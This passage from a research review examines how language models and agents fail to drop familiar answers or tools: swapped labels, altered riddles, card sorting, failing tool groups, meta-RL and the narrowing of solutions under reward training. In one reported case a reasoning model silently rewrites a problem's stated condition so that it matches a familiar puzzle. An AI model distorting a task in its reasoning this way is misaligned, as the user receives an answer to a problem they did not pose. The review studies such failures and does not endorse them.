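In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 labelled examples of each category, such as positive and negative reviews, and asked them to label a new example. In some prompts they swapped every label, so positive reviews were labelled "negative". They scored the answers by the ordinary labels, so a model that ignored the swap would keep its usual score, and a model that followed it would fall below the 50% expected from guessing.

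Small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's stronger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%, so the model followed the swapped labels on most questions. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. Accuracy in Google's PaLM family fell as low as 31%. The PaLM models in this comparison had the same training data and differed only in size, so their results show an effect of size, not longer training.

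The larger models were also better at learning meaningless labels. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much of their accuracy and large ones lost little.

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, helped PaLM models learn meaningless labels, and the smallest model gained 9.6 percentage points. But no instruction-tuned PaLM model scored below chance when the labels were swapped. The tuning seems to have improved learning from examples but strengthened the models' reliance on what words normally mean even more. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared correct examples with inverted ones in small models and again found that small models could not flip their labels.

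### Familiar phrases

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. One of the 11 winning tasks, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to "heavy" and to the usual ending, "fonder". Small models chose the requested word more often than chance, but accuracy fell with size in most model families. GPT-4 scored below chance.

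Another winning task redefines a symbol. If π is redefined as 462, its first digit is 4, but larger models were more likely than smaller ones to answer 3. People agreed with the intended answers to both tasks in every example the researchers checked.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those on swapped labels, because the prompts contained different amounts of evidence against the familiar answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's memory favours the familiar answer by 1,000 to 1, and each example of a new rule doubles the odds in favour of the new answer. Ten examples would just outweigh memory, and the 32 in a swapped-label prompt would far outweigh it, but a single instruction might not. If a larger model knew the quote better, and its memory favoured the usual ending by 10,000 to 1, it would need 14 examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding examples to Memo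 Trap helped models of every size in one family, although accuracy still fell at the largest sizes.

Most of these comparisons vary model size and amount of training together, but McKenzie and colleagues also tested the effect of training separately. They tested models from the AI company Anthropic, using 15 copies of each saved at points from 33.6 million to 400 billion tokens of training. Small models kept improving on both Memo Trap and the redefinition task. Large models improved at first and then got worse, while still training on the same kind of text.

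This is some of the most direct evidence that longer training can make a language model less able to depart from a familiar response. It resembles the rise and fall of in-context learning in small transformers. It isn't a close match for overtraining in rats, though, because the models read varied text rather than repeating one phrase for one reward.

Accuracy did not always keep falling as models grew. Jason Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the 11 tasks to PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest used about five times as much computation in training as any model in the original contest. Accuracy fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose steadily on one. They suggest that medium-sized models become good at an easier task that resembles the real one, such as completing the famous quote, and that only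 larger models can ignore the easier task.

The recovery was often small. Jason Wei and colleagues count Memo Trap among the six, but the largest PaLM model still did worse on it than the smallest. A worked example with step-by-step reasoning helped more, raising Memo Trap scores in every PaLM model with at least 8 billion parameters. These models could therefore often produce the unfamiliar ending if they reasoned first.

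### Altered riddles and puzzles

Recent tests use whole problems that models have probably seen many times. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) altered 30 riddles so that they no longer needed a trick, and gave both versions to nine language models and 100 people. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday.

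The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly compared with 50.5% of the originals. In about nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model looked for a trick that was no longer there.

To measure memory, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows the results for the six proprietary models.

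| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |

When a model recalled a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones, so a model can memorize a riddle without always repeating the original answer when the riddle changes. Performance on altered riddles also didn't rise or fall consistently with model strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1, and Claude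 Opus 4.6 did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so most of the people had no memorised answer to suppress. The models also had to give an answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none used the extended reasoning that many current models can do before they answer. Expecting a trick leads to mistakes here, but the researchers acknowledge that it is sensible when almost every question in that form has one.

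Other tests suggest that the wording of a familiar puzzle triggers the old answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that they often gave stock solutions that no longer fitted. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), every model did better when the researchers moved an altered puzzle into a new setting with different wording. The familiar wording had evidently kept the models from solving many altered puzzles that they could otherwise solve. Newer models did better overall.

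Extended reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that a problem has changed, but the model can also use it to justify ignoring the change. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B, on slightly altered mathematics problems and puzzles. One was based on a famous problem about breeding rabbits, whose numbers follow the Fibonacci sequence, but it stated that some rabbits were permanently infertile. In its reasoning, a model changed this to "temporarily infertile", which turned the problem back into the familiar one.

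### Sorting cards by a changing rule

Altered puzzles test whether a model departs from what it learned in training. In card-sorting tests, the rule changes without warning, which shows whether the model can abandon a rule it has just worked out from feedback.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. They described the cards in text and changed the rule every 10 to 15 cards. The models sorted between 27% and 44% of the 102 cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. The models did not improve as they received more feedback about the current rule, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

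Larger models were not consistently better. The larger Gemma model sorted 43% of the cards correctly and the smaller one 27%, but the larger Llama and Qwen models did slightly worse than their smaller counterparts. De Langis and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering, because the human tests they were adapting require quick responses.

More recent models do much better when they can reason. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on text and image versions of card sorting. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row. A model's score for each rule was five divided by the number of guesses the model needed to complete that rule, so seven guesses scored 0.71. The final score was the average over all the rules, with zero for any the model did not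 complete.

The best models matched or exceeded the range of 11 human participants on the text version. Models generally did worse when they had to read the cards from images. With images, weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to one that feedback had ruled out.

The two studies used different models and procedures, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning and how much from better training. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the models a full record of their earlier moves, so the models didn't have to remember the feedback, but they still had to infer from it when the rule had changed.

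The leading models of late 2025 could therefore follow a changing rule in text about as well as people. But most leading models of early 2026 still often gave the old answer to a familiar riddle if they had no chance to reason. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show what the newest ones can do.

### A tool that fails without warning

A language-model agent runs inside software called a harness, which lets the model use tools and records what has happened. During a long session, an agent may come to rely on a tool and then have to find another when the first stops working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) turns this situation into a version of card sorting.

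In the main experiment, a user repeatedly asks the agent to find a time for a meeting and draft a message about it. The agent has three groups of five tools for finding a time. All 15 tools take the same information and return the same kind of result, and they differ only in name and description. Only one group works at a time. Tools in the other two return a failure notice with no further detail, and the agent is not told when the working group changes.

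Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three copies. In one copy A starts working again, in another C works for the first time, and in the third B keeps working. After turn 65, each of the two copies that changed splits into three in the same way. In every split, the copy in which nothing changes is the no-shift control. The copies have the same history up to the split, so any consistent difference between them should come from the change of tools and not from the length of the session.

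The score is based on the share of the agent's calls that go to the working group. Ye counts only calls to the three groups that find meeting times, and multiplies the shares from each period after turn 15:

Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

If an agent makes 80% of its calls to B in the first of these periods and 50% to C in the next, its score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An agent that calls only A while B and C are working scores 0. An agent that calls one tool from every group on every turn always finds a working tool, but only a third of its calls in each period go to the working group, so it scores 0.11 after two periods and 0.04 after three.

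Ye also measured how often an agent kept to a single routine, calling the same combination of groups on every turn of a period in which it called any. The table gives this rate, the scores at turn 65, and the share of turns on which the agent completed its task after the move to C. Each model had 16 runs.

| Model | Periods with a single routine | Score if B keeps working | Score if A works again | Score if C starts working | Tasks completed with C working |
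|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 60% |

Keeping to a single routine is a problem when the routine leaves out the only group that works. An agent that always calls that group also keeps to a single routine, but that isn't a failure.

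### Low scores with different causes

GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest scores but completed the most tasks. In the no-shift control, where B kept working, it scored only 0.28, almost the same as when A started working again, so reluctance to switch can't be the main reason for its low score. It usually called the working tool group and one or two others on the same turn. The extra calls lowered its score but didn't stop it from completing the task. A task counts as complete if the agent uses at least one working tool for finding a time, uses the supporting tools it needs, and takes no forbidden action such as sending the email.

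GPT-5.5 completed an average of 92% of its tasks across the nine points at which Ye measured performance. Its worst result was 69%, after A had started working again and C had then replaced it. In that period it did not call C on 31% of turns, so it sometimes had trouble finding a new group as well.

DeepSeek's score fell by about half when the working group of tools changed. Its runs also varied widely, because it tended to pick one group early and stay with it. In one run, it called only tools from A in the turns around the change from B to C and throughout the period that followed, although A had stopped working after turn 15. In its reasoning, it wrote that the calls had failed but never proposed trying another group. Instead, it took meeting times from a supporting tool and continued this way for 25 turns.

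An agent can fail to let go of a group only if it has settled on it. Ye therefore looked at the last five turns before the change from B to C, and counted an agent as settled if at least 80% of its calls went to B. DeepSeek had settled in 12 of its 16 runs. In those runs, whenever it failed to call C, it called B. Psychologists call this pattern perseveration, which means continuing to use a rule that has stopped working.

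MiMo had settled on B in only two of its 16 runs, so most of its difficulty was finding a reliable group in the first place. In one run, it responded to the change by roughly doubling its calls to A and B, without trying C.

Clearer error messages, stating that the failed tools were temporarily unavailable, barely changed the average scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, although this test had only four or five runs per model. The way the tools were described mattered more. In two other settings, Ye presented the groups of tools either as parts of one service or as competing providers, and the agents usually called fewer groups when these were presented as competitors. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five on each turn to calling about one. Its habit of calling several groups was therefore partly a response to how the tools were presented.

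### An instruction to switch after failure

Ye also told the agents to keep using the tool that had just worked, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups on the same turn. Harlow's monkeys could have solved their problems with much the same rule.

The table shows each model's average score over all nine points, with and without the instruction. It also gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many public tests and is used here as a rough measure of capability.

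| Model | Intelligence Index | Score without the instruction | Score with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 36 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The large gain for GPT-5.5 overstates how much more useful it became. It was already completing 92% of its tasks, so completion could rise by at most 8 percentage points. Most of the gain must have come from dropping extra calls, as instructed.

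DeepSeek's gain is better evidence of improved adaptation. When C was the working group, DeepSeek failed to call it on 36% of turns without the instruction, but called it at least once on every turn with the instruction. In one run, when C replaced B, it tried B, then A, then C within a single turn, and used only C from then on. DeepSeek could therefore switch but often didn't unless told to, so in Schulz and Scheuber's terms, its earlier persistence was a disposition and not a missing ability.

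The two weaker models hardly benefited. MiMo failed to call C more often, on 44% of turns, up from 34%. These models may have had trouble following the strategy over a long session, but the experiment doesn't show why.

### Capability is not training length

In this experiment, the more capable models were more likely to keep using the working tool and to follow the instruction. But the experiment tested only four models, each from a different developer, and they differed in size, design, training data and fine-tuning. It doesn't show how long each model had trained, so its results can't separate the effect of longer training from these other differences.

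Two smaller checks support the patterns but don't measure the effect of training length. Ye ran Claude Opus 4.8 six times on one sequence of changes. Like GPT-5.5, it kept calling C along with other groups when C first started working, and it completed 99% of its tasks. When A worked again, 97% of its calls went to A, so it could also narrow its choices. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo behaved much the same in a different harness, with four runs each.

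The agents' preference for a group also differed from a rat's habit because it came from the record of earlier calls in the context, while their weights stayed fixed. A new session would remove that record, whereas an overtrained rat keeps its habit when it returns to the lever the next day. Training may have given a model a general tendency to repeat what its context shows, but it did not teach DeepSeek to prefer group B.

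The experiment also does not show whether more practice within a session makes an agent more persistent. Testing that would require varying how long a group worked before it failed, but the first two changes always came after turns 15 and 40. The later results suggest only that the agents' earlier path mattered little, since their share of calls to B was about the same whether they returned to it from A or from C.

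Ye suggests reinforcement learning on tool use over many turns for the models that did not respond to the instruction. This would add to a model's total training, but its effect on persistence would depend on whether the tasks rewarded the model for changing its approach after a failure.

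## Rewarding language models for one attempt or for several

Reward training usually scores each attempt at a task separately, so it does little to teach a language model to learn from a failure and try something else. ORBIT, the training method in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, instead gives the model three attempts at the same game and rewards the total number of wins. The researchers compared ORBIT with training that rewarded a single attempt. Both methods started from Qwen3-8B and used the same games.

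### Three attempts at the same game

After each attempt, the game returns to its starting state. The hidden details, such as the positions of the mines in Minesweeper, stay the same, and the record of earlier attempts stays in the model's context. The reward is

*R* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃

where each *s* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The model plays four such sequences for each game, and the training algorithm compares each total with the group's average. If the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1, so the algorithm makes the actions in the last sequence more likely, including those in any attempt that failed.

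The number of attempts rewarded could affect which strategy training favours. Suppose one strategy wins 40% of the time on every attempt. Another uses the first attempt to explore, winning 10% of the time, and then wins 80% of the time on each of the next two. Single-attempt training favours the first strategy, which has 0.4 expected wins against 0.1. Over three attempts, the second strategy is better, with 1.7 expected wins against 1.2.

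Each of the five training games hides something the model can work out: an opponent's tendencies in rock-paper-scissors, the mines in Minesweeper, a word in Hangman and Wordle, and the contents of the deck in a simplified Blackjack. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the model on two games it had not trained on. In Maze, it sees only the four neighbouring squares and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses at a three-digit code and learns after each one how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place.

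The table shows the share of games won on the third attempt, out of 256 mazes and 256 codes.

| Training on the five games | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Rewarded for one attempt | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In Maze, single-attempt training produced most of the improvement. In Mastermind, the model's score was 0.06 lower after single-attempt training, a drop small enough to be chance, while ORBIT more than doubled the original score. Mastermind may depend more on memory, because without clues from earlier attempts, a perfect player could find at most 73 of the 120 possible codes in three guesses. A player who used all the clues from six earlier guesses would nearly always win the third attempt, so ORBIT's score of 0.59 leaves a lot of room for improvement.

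The researchers also counted how many new states, such as unvisited squares, the model reached after failing. On the second attempt it averaged 1.64 without either kind of training, 4.11 after single-attempt training and 4.69 after ORBIT. On the third attempt the averages were 0.94, 1.27 and 1.48. Single-attempt training therefore accounts for most of the extra exploration, and ORBIT's advantage in wins probably comes more from making better use of what the model had already seen. The averages aren't perfectly comparable, because each covers only the games that particular model had failed.

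ORBIT worked better with larger models. Among versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, size mattered most on the third attempt. It mattered little on the first, where the largest model sometimes did worse, perhaps because it was using that attempt to gather information. The 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. However, the researchers compared sizes using the saved copy of each model that did best on third attempts, which makes the scores look somewhat better than those of a copy chosen in advance.

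Training lasted only 100 steps, and the experiment used only two test games. The researchers plotted total wins during those steps, but total wins can rise because first attempts improve, even if the model gets no better at learning from failure. The experiment therefore shows the effect of changing the reward, but not whether longer training makes a model adapt faster or slower.

### Recovering from failure

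ORBIT's model may also have played more games than the model it was compared with, since each of its sequences contained three games. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage. Its method, LaMer, used eight sequences of up to three attempts at each task, while the single-attempt training used 24 separate attempts. After each failure, the LaMer model wrote itself a note about what had gone wrong. The actions in a failed attempt earned partial credit of 0.6 if the next attempt succeeded and 0.36 if the one after that did.

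The table compares LaMer with the best single-attempt method, using Qwen3-4B. The figures are cumulative, so "within three" includes successes on the first and second attempts.

| Task | One-attempt training: within one | Within three | LaMer: within one | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

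In Minesweeper, LaMer's model later won 54% of the games it had failed on the first attempt, compared with about 6% for the other model. But it also failed more often on the first attempt, in both Minesweeper and shopping. Single-attempt training may still be the better choice when a mistake would be serious or there is no second chance.

The benefit extended to some new tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation, then tested them on two others. LaMer's model succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for single-attempt training, and on 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The model's notes seem to have been especially useful. In Minesweeper, success within three attempts rose from 74.4% to 80.5% when the model kept only its notes, and fell to 69.5% when it kept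 only the record of its moves.

Single-attempt training can also make a model repeat an answer that has just failed. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on maths problems, then told it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where it failed five times, it gave the same answer all five times. The researchers also examined models released by other groups. In one with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of answers that differed from earlier ones fell from 38.0% to 15.4% after reward training, although the drop was much smaller in some others.

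Liu and colleagues then trained models with up to five attempts per problem and no feedback except an instruction to try again. With a three-billion-parameter model, this raised success within five attempts from 79.7% to 88.5% on similar maths problems. Training with up to ten attempts brought no significant further gain. Success on a general-knowledge test rose more, from 66.8% to 85.2%, but its questions have only four options, so a model can get every one right within five attempts by never repeating an answer.

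### Solving a problem at least once

What a model does after failing is one kind of flexibility. Another is the range of problems it can solve when it has many independent attempts and no memory of the earlier ones. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem, its chance of doing so at least once is

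1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Training can improve single answers while narrowing this range. In the invented example below, a model becomes much better at problem A but can no longer solve problem B.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem,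 one original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in a maths test than its trained version.

The range of problems the model could solve narrowed as training continued. In one experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily declined. A model can guess a correct answer in that many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one test, an original model had solved 25 of these problems, and it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them.

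One cause is that the model's choices become less random. Training makes a model more likely to give the correct answers it already tends to give, so it has fewer chances to find others. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random, until it was as random as the original. This helped slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the original over many attempts, so lost randomness explains only part of the narrowing. They left open whether much more training could reverse it.

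### Longer and more varied training

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, argued that a model can learn new kinds of solution if training lasts long enough. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for an unusually long time on varied tasks, and took several measures to keep its choices from becoming too uniform. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, by Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), Liu's team thought earlier studies had stopped training too soon, and reported that their own model found such solutions over time. Liu's team also argued that the narrowing occurs mainly in subjects the original model had learned well.

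*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's released models against the original model on 3,404 questions, mostly with more than a thousand attempts at each. Four of the ProRL researchers also worked on this study. The second released model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but never solved 175 that the original did. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, because a model that rarely solves a question may fail it on every attempt, but it would not normally produce over three times as many losses as gains.

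The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, against 12% for the original, but both solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts. Training had made solutions much easier to find without letting the model solve any new puzzles. On three other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts, which supports ProRL's claim. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the original, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, against 40% for the original.

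Wu and colleagues also found that a model's wording can become more random while its final answers become less so. After ProRL's training, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of the next word or part of a word rose from 0.44 to 0.52, where 0 means no uncertainty. The same measure for its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Randomness in the wording is therefore a poor guide to how widely a model is searching.

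### Tasks that leave room for new solutions

Other experiments support ProRL's suggestion that the result depends on what the original model already knows. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that reward training widened the range of solutions on Zebra puzzles, logic puzzles that models probably see less often than maths in their earlier training. It also warns that pass@*k* depends on settings such as temperature. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved certain mazes in 512 attempts before reward training, but solved about 10% of mazes with two turns afterwards. It still struggled with mazes much harder than those in its training.

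*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this more directly by controlling everything a model had learned. In its artificial reasoning tasks, reward training added new abilities only when problems were slightly harder than those in pre-training. It raised pass@128 by up to 42% on these problems, but produced no such gain on problems the model had already covered or on much harder ones.

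Reward training may also help a model find new solutions when it can use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent with seven billion parameters to search for information. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the original agent solved 77 of 100 such questions and the reward-trained agent solved 81, although the trained agent did slightly worse with a single attempt. The training did not include maths, and the range of maths problems the agent could solve stayed the same size.

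This difference is small. The trained agent solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The contrast with imitation is clearer. An agent that Zhai and colleagues trained to copy expert searches on the same 200 training problems solved only 73 questions, and tried about a third as many different sequences of searches as the original. But imitation doesn't always narrow a model. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, training on worked maths solutions maintained or widened the range on all six tests, while reward training narrowed it on four.

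### Practising problems the model can already solve

Yao and colleagues suggest that narrowing and widening may be successive stages of the same training. They analysed a single choice between several options. In simplified form, the expected change in an option's score is proportional to

π(*r* − *r̄*)

where π is the option's current probability, *r* is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward across all options. Suppose a familiar option has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.8, a bad one has a probability of 0.399 and no reward, and the best has a probability of only 0.001 and a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.48. The familiar option's score rises in proportion to 0.6 × 0.32, or 0.19, while the best option's rises in proportion to only 0.0005. Once the familiar option has displaced the bad one, the average reward is about 0.8. The familiar option then stops gaining, and the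 best one can slowly replace it.

In practice, the second stage may never happen, because the model has to try the best option before training can strengthen it. If a model gives eight answers to a problem on each of 20 passes through the training set, an option with a probability of 0.001 has only about a 15% chance of appearing even once. Wu and colleagues also saw the opposite order in a run of 300 steps, where the range on two difficult maths tests widened slightly partway through training and then fell below its starting point. A longer run might have widened it again, but ProRL's much longer training still ended with more losses than gains.

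Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to continuing to train on problems the model can already solve, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If one of eight answers to a problem is correct, the model's chance of solving it on each attempt is probably around one in eight, so 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's most frequent answers even more frequent.

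They trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 7,500 maths problems, going through the whole set 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average success with one attempt on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model got 64.3% of the training problems right at least seven times out of eight, up from 16.0% early on.

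To test their explanation, Chen and colleagues trained other copies of the model only on problems it solved at a particular rate. Copies trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts ended with a higher pass@256 than the original model on the harder tests. Copies trained on problems they already solved more often tended to end up solving a narrower range of problems. Even ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

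These later passes resemble overtraining in rats more closely than most language-model training does, because the model keeps practising problems it has learned for the same reward. The model's range of solutions narrowed, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether it also became slower to change an answer after failing. Stopping earlier reduced the narrowing. With a training method that already limits this effect, pass@256 on one of the harder tests was 80.9% before training, 79.4% after five passes and 77.9% after 20. However, success with one attempt was lower after five passes (36.0%) than after 20 (38.9%).

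## Testing an artificial agent by making its outcome worthless

None of the meta-RL or language-model experiments described so far, including Chen and colleagues' long training of maths models, used a devaluation test after training. Applying the test to a network takes some care, because certain networks would fail it however little training they had.

### How an agent could find out

Schulz and Scheuber point out that a language model's reply depends only on its weights, its context and a random draw among the options these leave open. The same is true of any network with fixed weights, if its context includes whatever its memory has kept from earlier input. Suppose a network has learned to press a lever for pellets. The experimenter freezes its weights, decides that pellets are now worth nothing, and returns the network to the lever without delivering any. The chance that it presses is

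*P*(press) = *f*(weights, input)

and the experimenter's decision has changed neither. The network will press exactly as often as an identical copy whose pellets kept their worth, whether it has had ten training trials or ten million. Its pressing fits the definition of a habit, but overtraining did not cause it.

A rat can detect that the pellets have lost their value, because falling ill after eating them changes its brain, and a rat that has eaten its fill is still full when the lever returns. An artificial agent needs some equivalent, and the table lists possible ones.

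| Agent | What could carry the change in worth | Can it pass the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, sees only its surroundings | Nothing | No |
| Fixed weights, receives its rewards as input | Its memory of meeting the worthless outcome away from the lever | Only if it can recognise the outcome and has learned to use this information |
| Fixed weights, receives a goal or instruction as input | The new goal or instruction | Yes, if it uses that input |
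| Weights that keep changing | Training on the worthless outcome away from the lever | Only if that training also changes how it acts at the lever |

To pass this test, an agent needs more than its rewards as input. The bandit network of Wang and colleagues received its last reward as a single number, so a worthless pellet and a missing pellet would both have appeared as 0. The network would need separate inputs for the pellet and its worth. It would also need earlier training in which the worth of outcomes sometimes changed, because otherwise it couldn't have learned how such a change should affect its choices.

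A language model has an advantage here, because an experimenter can write "pellets are now worthless" in its context, and its training on text has probably taught it what follows from that. It could stop pressing at once, without any change to its weights.

### A network that copies its own behaviour

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an agent that does become less flexible with practice. It has two recurrent networks. The control network chooses the actions. The default network learns to imitate the control network, but noise in its connections keeps it simple. Training maximises

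*R* − λ[*L*(π₀) + *L*(π|π₀)]

where *R* is the expected reward, π is the control network's way of choosing and π₀ is the default's. *L*(π₀) measures how complicated the default is, *L*(π|π₀) measures how far the control network departs from it, and λ sets the size of both penalties. The agent therefore does best when a simple default covers most of what it does.

In the first phase of the overtraining simulation, which lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials, pressing a lever gave a reward of 1 half the time, and a second action, called leisure, always gave 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing gave no reward, while leisure still gave 0.1. Agents with a longer first phase were more likely to still be pressing the lever at the end of the second. Removing the default network weakened this effect.

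A rough calculation shows how much of the result comes from the design. The preprint, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), gives the penalty for departing from the default a weight of 0.1 in this simulation. If the default stays fixed for a moment, the best odds of pressing for the control network are

default's odds × exp((reward for pressing − reward for leisure) / 0.1)

In the first phase, pressing yields 0.4 more reward on average than not pressing, so the control network's odds of pressing are about 55 times the default's. The default then moves towards the control network, which raises the control network's odds further. In the second phase, pressing yields 0.1 less than not pressing, so the default's odds are only 2.7 times the control network's. If the default presses half the time, the control network should press 27% of the time. If long practice has brought the default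 to 99%, the control network should still press 97% of the time. Pressing will decline as the default catches up, but much more slowly than it rose.

Persistence after long practice therefore follows almost directly from a component that copies past behaviour and a penalty for departing from it. Moskovitz and colleagues did not fit the agent to the animal results, and they derive both parts from a general argument that compressing behaviour helps an agent cope with new tasks. But the simulation only shows what happens in a network with this structure, which most trained networks lack. On a related bandit task, the agent with the default tended to repeat its earlier choices regardless of reward, while an agent trained only to maximise reward did not.

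The simulation also wasn't a devaluation test, because it removed the reward for pressing and let the agent learn from its absence throughout the 750 trials. The result concerns how quickly the agent relearns.

The same design made the agent faster at learning to reach new goals. It practised for 40,000 episodes in a grid of four rooms with goals on half of the available squares, and the goals then moved to the other half. It found the shortest paths to the new goals in fewer trials than a similar agent without the penalty on complexity. Moskovitz and colleagues write in the preprint that generalization "can cut both ways". A default that contains general skills helps with a related task, but it gets in the way when an action that has always been rewarded stops being rewarded.

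In another version, a cue indicated one of two goals, and it indicated the same one 90% of the time. The complete agent followed the cue to either goal. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the default went to the more common goal every time. It had received the cue throughout training but had learned to ignore it.

### Agents that combine habits and plans

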